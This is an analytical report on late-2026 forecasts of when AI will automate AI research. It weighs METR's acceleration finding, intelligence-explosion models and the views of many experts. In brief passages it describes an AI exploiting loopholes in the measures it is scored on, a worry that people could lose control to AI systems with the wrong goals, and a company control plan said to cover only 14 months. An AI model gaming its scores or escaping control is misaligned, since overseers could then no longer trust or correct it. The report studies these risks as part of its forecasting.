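Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the change is plausibly due to AI. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

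### How twice as fast becomes 1.7 times

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast based largely on it. The project needed to estimate the acceleration due to AI alone, because other causes, such as hiring, do not feed back on themselves in the same way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated this acceleration at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

Two simple calculations give about the same figure. If causes of acceleration multiply, AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. If they add, AI's share of the measured increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.8 × 0.9, which makes the pace 1.72 times the old one. The result depends much more on the starting figure. By the first calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would give 1.2 to 2.4, and the 1.4 from the analysis of all developers would give 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a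 researcher who studies AI acceleration, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a result of 1.3 would not be much of a surprise.

Less than three months before the 1.7 figure, the project had run its simulation with each author's assumptions. Even with Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%.

### The November forecast

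All the authors now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which they also describe as AI that can automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
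| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The full simulation, restricted to runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The method based on index points gives December if staff reports of earlier speed-ups are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI.

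Most of these methods ignore further acceleration, so their dates could be too late. But they all rely heavily on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so the six similar dates are not independent evidence. If the 1.7 figure is wrong, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

For the restricted simulation, the project kept only the runs in which AI had accelerated progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. This treats the 1.7 as a fact, but a forecaster who trusted the August model should also doubt the measurement. Suppose she gave such an acceleration a 4% chance, and thought METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After METR's report, she should put the chance at 25%. Someone who had never trusted the model would go higher, and the project clearly does. But it does so because the model was wrong, which is also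 a reason to distrust the few remaining runs. The project adds that also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later, since it implies that the speed-up has been growing more slowly.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but could not reach a firm conclusion. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main result.

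### Revisions since April 2025

The project's forecasts first moved later, then earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and his co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because its authors had become less confident that AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The forecasts began to move earlier with *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

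| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the April 2026 revision | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates the change, because SAR is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. In August Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast much more. He had given a 50% chance that coding alone would still need people in January 2030, and a 10% chance that it would need them until 2070.

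The forecasters revised their forecasts in April mainly because of METR's revised horizons, several new models and a shorter estimated doubling time. In November they revised them mainly because of one METR report. They do respond to evidence, including evidence that their forecasts were too early. But the December model had already revised how much AI speeds up research before full automation, and METR's report then surprised them on that same point. A forecast that changes by years on this question will probably change again if the next measurement is different.

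### How AI research could feed on itself

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for a much faster pace. The paper was published on 28 September by the Cambridge programme on AI science and policy. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, the authors expect that within two years AI will automate most complex AI research projects, of the kind that take people months.

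Their argument starts from the fact that training a top human researcher takes many years, but once one AI can do the job, a company can run as many copies as it has computing power for. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, reports the estimate that a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if each copy cost about as much to run as today's best models. The leading companies now employ thousands. Improving the underlying model would also improve every copy.

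Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the returns to research, which the paper calls r. In the usual definition, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the problems, and each doubling takes less time than the one before:

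| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1.0 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter |

Chan and colleagues cite studies of three areas of AI research that put r between about 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if AI fully automated research and similar returns continued, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

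### Computing power, experiments and harder problems

The table above treats researchers as the only input to research, but AI researchers, human or artificial, also have to run experiments on computers. A company can copy a program much more easily than it can build a data centre, and millions of copies would compete with those experiments for the same machines.

Economists often represent this by multiplying labour and computing power, each raised to a power below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version from Greenblatt in which

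software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour grows tenfold while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up only 3.5 times. The condition for an explosion also becomes stricter, because r multiplied by 0.55 now has to exceed 1, which means r has to be above 1.8. If the historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 measure what happens when labour and computing power grow together, as they did in the past, only the top of that range would meet this condition. Companies are still buying more computing power, but the pace then depends partly on construction and funding, which AI cannot yet speed up nearly as much.

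Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to argue that the feedback is already strong. Capability grows through training compute and better methods, and METR says that growth in training compute did not speed up. If better methods used to provide between half and two-thirds of capability growth, they must now be arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the growth rate of capability to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, between 4 and 9. Her final estimate is about 10, because Anthropic has been using up the easier ideas more quickly for months and so needs ever more research to maintain even a constant rate of progress.

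This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, which is some evidence for it, but both numbers are uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see its redacted parts. She says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. A company whose researchers suddenly become much faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since their ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. Labour alone would have to speed up 5.3 times to make methods arrive 2.5 times as fast. If computing power for experiments rises above its old trend by the same factor as labour, a factor of 2.5 for each is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below 50%, and says that this does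 not depend on the exact equation.

This is the strongest technical reply to the November forecasts, because Tadepalli accepts METR's measurement and still weakens the conclusion. However, he argues from incentives and infers the extra computing power instead of observing it. METR saw Anthropic's private data and ruled out training compute, but the public report does not show how much of the acceleration came from additional experiments. If he is right, less of the feedback comes from AI labour, and a company's progress will slow if it cannot keep expanding its experiments. A government could then slow the process by limiting computing power for research.

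Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether METR considered and rejected Tadepalli's explanation. The finding also covers only a short period, and harder problems and scarce computing power could still prevent a tenfold speed-up even if they allow a twofold or threefold one.

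Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a different limit, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A company must find an improvement, train a model that uses it and deploy that model before the model can find the next improvement. Some economic models omit this delay, so their curves can reach infinity at a particular date. Ord shows that this cannot happen unless the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero.

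Progress could still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first multiplies AI's capability by two, the next by four, the next by eight and so on. After a year AI would be 1,024 times as capable and growth would still be speeding up, but capability would never become infinite. In a position paper summarised in Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, 14 Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, also predict that superintelligence will come through a cascade of breakthroughs rather than a single leap. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, so many human-level systems working together might qualify.

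## What individual experts argue

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. On 13 November, eight days after METR published its report on Anthropic, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He next interviewed Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

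Patel and Christiano have slightly different milestones in mind. Patel means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. Christiano means AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano's milestone is harder to reach, and he thinks the year is twice as likely to pass without it as with it.

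### Why it could come soon

Patel does not think today's models are nearly general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. His argument requires AI to master only one job, AI research. He thinks this is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. After that, he expects one year to bring as much progress as the six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

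Patel bases this largely on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel largely accepts this, but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is only part of that. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can measure both.

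His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Other researchers had already identified its main ingredient, a method called attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. A very persistent AI that knew the whole literature might have done so. But the right combination is easy to pick out in hindsight. An AI working in 2015 would have had to test many combinations that failed, and each test takes computing power, which Tadepalli expects to be the scarce input.

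Cindy Wu objects that somebody has to define a measure of progress before an AI can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas such as "good judgement" into something a program can score, without leaving a loophole for the AI to exploit. Patel replies that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from filtering it and generating more of it artificially, which AI researchers can do without being experts in any other field.

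This is a good answer for the kind of progress the study measured. OpenAI evidently agrees about text prediction. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company calls perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, its "closest approximation of model IQ". Wu's objection still applies to abilities that such scores barely measure. GPT-6 Astra presumably predicts text extremely well, but it misread its own blank results in Epoch AI's trial. If an automated researcher makes mistakes like that, people will have to check its work, and the feedback loop will run only as fast as they can check it.

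The other evidence that AI already does much of the work comes from inside the companies. Patel cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, in which daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest tenth of users rose from about $1,000 at the beginning of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The increase strongly suggests that the researchers find the agents useful, but it does not mean that research rose sevenfold too, especially since OpenAI is buying from itself.

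### What the heads of the companies expect

Company leaders see models months before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but it is less clear that they have shared what they know. In early December Sam Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of and would discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). That describes a product and gives no date or definition that anyone could check. He had predicted in August that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of 2026. That prediction has a date, but OpenAI would judge whether it had come true.

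Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, but could also take much longer.

Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, during 2026. In April he thought it very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. His June forecast covered mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October forecast covered October 2028 to October 2029. The later forecast therefore starts about eight months earlier and ends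 about twenty months earlier.

The Chinese report says Hassabis based the change partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. This is odd evidence for AGI. Isomorphic's software may be very good at predicting how a drug binds to a protein, but that is a narrow skill, and the company was still preparing its first trial in people. Hassabis has proposed a much more relevant test, which *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls the Einstein Test. A developer would train a system only on what physicists knew in about 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

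In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the day-to-day management of Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (*Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). The restructuring followed delayed models and several prominent departures (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Hassabis's October forecast is therefore well informed, but it is not an official view from the person in charge.

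### Why it could take longer

People who expect a longer wait mostly point to things that current systems do badly. Some of these complaints are out of date.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used to argue that language models could not carry out long chains of reasoning because their errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and can never recover, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and practically zero after 10,000. The mathematics is right, but a model that produces a correct proof after 88 hours must be finding and fixing its mistakes. The argument still holds when the model can't tell that it has gone wrong, which happens often in ordinary office work but rarely in mathematics.

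LeCun also argues that a system cannot learn how the world works from text alone, and needs to build a model of it from video and other sensory data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model in 2024. In January 2026 he called language models a dead end for superintelligence, and he has left Meta to found a company that pursues his alternative. LeCun's comparison doesn't prove that vision is necessary, since people born blind get very little visual data and still reason well. It is better evidence that children learn far more efficiently than language models do.

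François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence centres on efficiency, is the sceptic whose forecast has changed most. In 2024 he argued that language models had set AGI research back by drawing money and attention away from other ideas. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because the newest models had begun to show some real ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. That points to about 2030, close to Patel's forecast. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, still declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI in September 2026.

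Gary Marcus has not changed his main position, as his September reply to Jensen Huang showed. AI systems have still not completed most of the ten tasks he set with Miles Brundage. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit, rule-based reasoning. He may have been partly right, since many recent mathematical results came from combining a language model with a program that checks every step of the proof. But companies have added such programs fairly easily, so being right about the method does not mean that AGI is far away.

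The objection that models do not learn on the job has held up best, and, unusually, people on both sides accept it. Patel spent a year and a half arguing that this weakness would keep AI from automating most white-collar work, and he still thinks so. But he changed his mind about whether AI has to overcome the problem before it can do AI research. If AI doesn't have to, automated researchers might solve the problem and remove the sceptics' best objection.

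The same reply applies to LeCun's claim that AGI needs new methods, though he may well be right. When people were the only researchers, needing new methods was a reason to expect a wait of unknown length, since nobody can schedule a discovery. That reason is weaker if AI can try ideas thousands of times faster, but still strong if AI mostly recombines existing ideas, as Epoch's graders found it did in research tasks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disputes that breakthroughs are necessary. At an October conference described in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), she defined a "minimum viable superintelligence" as AI that handles every medium, works alone for long periods and keeps learning. She thought ordinary progress could get there "soon", by which she meant perhaps five to ten years.

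Toner also suggested that some physical tasks, such as braiding a child's hair, might stay hard for machines, and that this might not matter. Such tasks would delay full automation of labour but not TED-AI. Robots are still far behind people at most physical work.

### The argument that use spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the date of AGI is the wrong thing to argue about. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slow process of people and firms changing how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformation of the economy to take decades too, with hospitals, courts and banks changing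 slowest because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

Revenue is one measure of this. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, and the company's quarterly revenue was already twelve times what it had been a year before. Factory owners bought electric motors far more slowly. However, customers can buy a lot of AI without reorganising anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to be slow.

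Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting world events. The recent success of specialised AI forecasters, which Alexander reports, casts doubt on that prediction. If these systems only match good teams, the prediction will have been right, though by a smaller margin than the essay suggests.

Slow adoption is a poor argument against an early date for AGI, because AI research is among the easiest jobs to change. A leading AI company builds the tools, employs the people who use them and can reorganise its research without anyone's permission. Slow adoption is a much better argument against the idea that everything else will change soon after AGI arrives. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that people in AI safety tend to hold together: that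 AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Someone could accept the first two and agree with Narayanan and Kapoor in rejecting the third.

In late 2025 they wrote a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that things would not be normal if companies built and deployed a strong AGI within the next decade. The two sides now mostly disagree about whether anyone will build such a system that soon.

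### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two agree on much more than Patel had expected. They differ mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

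The main disagreement is over whether the feedback loop can run for long on a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data from the real world. Erdil calls this a "software-only singularity", and it would give a company about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too thin to give it a high probability. His own estimate is 10–20% over the next three years, which is a little lower than Patel's summary suggests and covers a longer period.

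Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he says it could be 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. He thinks people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless the companies slow down substantially, and he corrected Patel for introducing him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years.

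Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which makes his view sound more different than it is. On the simplifying assumption that an explosion would lead straight to full automation, he would have about 20 points of probability before 2029 and 30 more between 2029 and 2040. The chance of full automation in a given year, if it hasn't already happened, would then be roughly 10% now and about 4% after 2029. The median alone doesn't show that he considers the next two years the riskiest.

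Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and a simple calculation supports them. It assumes that a reader trusts both men equally at first, and that Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance of an explosion by the end of 2028 and Erdil gives 20%. If no explosion has happened by then, the reader should give Erdil's view a weight of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.45), or 64%. If one has happened, Kokotajlo's view should get 73%, so neither outcome would settle which of them had reasoned better in 2026.

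Both also think the situation is serious enough at either probability to need a real plan, which does not yet exist. They agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty with China to handle superintelligence. They disagree about whether to pause now, which Erdil considers too early, and about how AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them. The second dispute is partly about whether it means much that current models are mostly pleasant.

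Their expectations for 2027 are more useful, because 2027 is nearly here. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, though Kokotajlo's own statement about automated research is more cautious. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His is the slower of the two views, but if his predictions come true, the old complaints about unfamiliar tasks and physical skill will be much weaker.

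### Interests, secrets and shared opinions

Nearly everyone quoted here has something to gain from being believed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis need investors to pay for data centres before the revenue exists, and investors have more reason to do so if AGI is near. LeCun's company is worth much more if language models can't lead to AGI. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and Kokotajlo is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, so both would find it awkward to change their positions.

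Still, experts' financial interests do not predict their opinions very well. Erdil works for the company that Hassabis chairs, but his dates are much later than Hassabis's, even allowing for his harder milestone. Kokotajlo was ready to give up OpenAI shares that made up most of his family's wealth to keep the right to criticise the company. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but speaks as a private citizen, wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Because this would restrict his own company, it is more credible than a chief executive's claim that the company's next product will be astonishing.

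OpenAI's leaders have also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. On 30 November they proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until these details are settled, the proposal does not require OpenAI to give anything up, so for now it is weak evidence of what Altman privately expects.

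Private information is harder to allow for. At the October conference, a friend of Pariser's at a major company told him that its plan for keeping AI under control covered the next 14 months, that a rival's plan was basically the same, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for after that. This remark may reveal more than a public forecast, because the friend was not trying to sell anything. But it came from one unnamed person at a gathering where, by Pariser's account, fear was just beneath the surface and most people he met already believed that AI would take over AI research during 2027.

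Shared belief of this kind makes agreement less informative. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.6 independent experts, and the average of a hundred would be barely more reliable. Patel was already debating these questions with his guests before he changed his mind. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both reassessed the outlook within days of METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, asks why anyone needed three people from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He thinks many people were catching up on evidence they should have accepted earlier, and that some have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

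He is a bit hard on them, since it was reasonable to discount Anthropic's account of its own speed until an outside group had looked at the data. But he is right that many of November's new dates are based on one report. Ramez Naam, a writer who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, had made a sceptic's case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Conclusions from him and the other sceptics about METR's findings would be more informative than another convert's forecast, because the sceptics have the least reason to agree with the majority.

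## How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1985 they were nowhere near it. He did not expect such machines to cause mass unemployment, because he thought people would go on doing whatever they did relatively well. That forecast has not been tested, because no such machines have been built. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both took almost forty years.

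Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger set of forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions in the set, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. They reduced each timeline to a single year, and more than a third of these years were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested the suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die, and found no sign of this.

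One of Armstrong and Sotala's main findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was mistaken. Katja Grace noticed that the spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. The column they had relied on recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Grace's group sorted the predictors by occupation, those who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. People who volunteered a date in public also expected it sooner than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to announce it.

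People still repeat the finding that AGI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, mostly as a joke about the field. But many of the predictions in the collection were made after 2000, and the median predicted date was in the 2030s, so a large share of them have not yet been proved wrong.

Surveys are a less selective record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with events up to 2023, and concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace "just right", though they expected some tasks too late and others too early. They expected a machine to write a high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT did so more than three years early. They expected one to fold laundry by about 2022, but Ege Erdil now expects machines to do it at human speed in 2027.

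The journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author write that language models surprised nearly everyone in 2022 and 2023, including researchers and superforecasters. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had found that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, published papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

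### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts of the previous 18 months, including those he had made as a member of LEAP. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

| Measure | Typical forecast | His own forecast | Result |
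| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Mostly lower than his | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (experts) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
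| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The experts' 14% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Their median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, so AI took only months to pass the level they expected in five years.

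Other data mostly support these results. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, recorded 40.7% for the end of 2025. Even if time horizons have doubled only every seven months since METR's spring result, the 80% horizon will be about seven hours at the end of the year, slightly above Todd's forecast. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's securities filing gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, compared with Todd's figure of about $65 billion for September. His own revenue forecast is the one he thinks may prove too high.

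He blames two mistakes for his early forecasts of slow progress. After progress sped up in 2024, he assumed that it would fall back about halfway to the old trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a hard benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects the same gain next time will guess far too low.

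Some of the misses in Todd's table are related, because the same few models produced the high scores, the longer horizons and much of the revenue. A forecaster who misjudged the speed of progress once would therefore miss on several rows. Extending an old trend also makes forecasts too slow when progress accelerates, as it did in this period, and too fast when it slows.

### The mathematics case

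The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median AI researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.) He cites the survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 survey had implied about 2050, so the researchers' date had, if anything, moved later. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, 21 months after the 2024 survey, while the researchers had expected a wait about 17 times as long.

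凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), a Chinese account, describes how OpenAI came to focus its new model on the Navier–Stokes problem. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It had begun training the model four days earlier, and set copies of the unfinished model to work on every open Millennium problem. The copies worked in teams and could exchange messages, run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. After about 50 hours, a team of nearly 100 solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved the copies working on other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, with the Euler solution as a starting point.

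About 10,000 copies were working on the problem when, after 88 hours, they found that a smooth fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. They had sent one another 2.7 million messages, and Altman put the cost at roughly $10 million. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers surveyed in 2024 probably did not imagine an effort on this scale.

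*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the versions with and without an outside force as separate problems, both now resolved with substantial help from AI.

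The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to explain it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On a strict reading, a forecast about AI solving such a problem by itself came true with Navier–Stokes but not with the Riemann proof, which a person and an AI produced together.

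LEAP had asked its experts whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their forecasts for 2040 were 81% in the most optimistic quarter of the panel and 30% in the least optimistic. Spread evenly over 15 years, these work out at about 10% and 2% a year, so even the optimists would have been surprised to see it within a year. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

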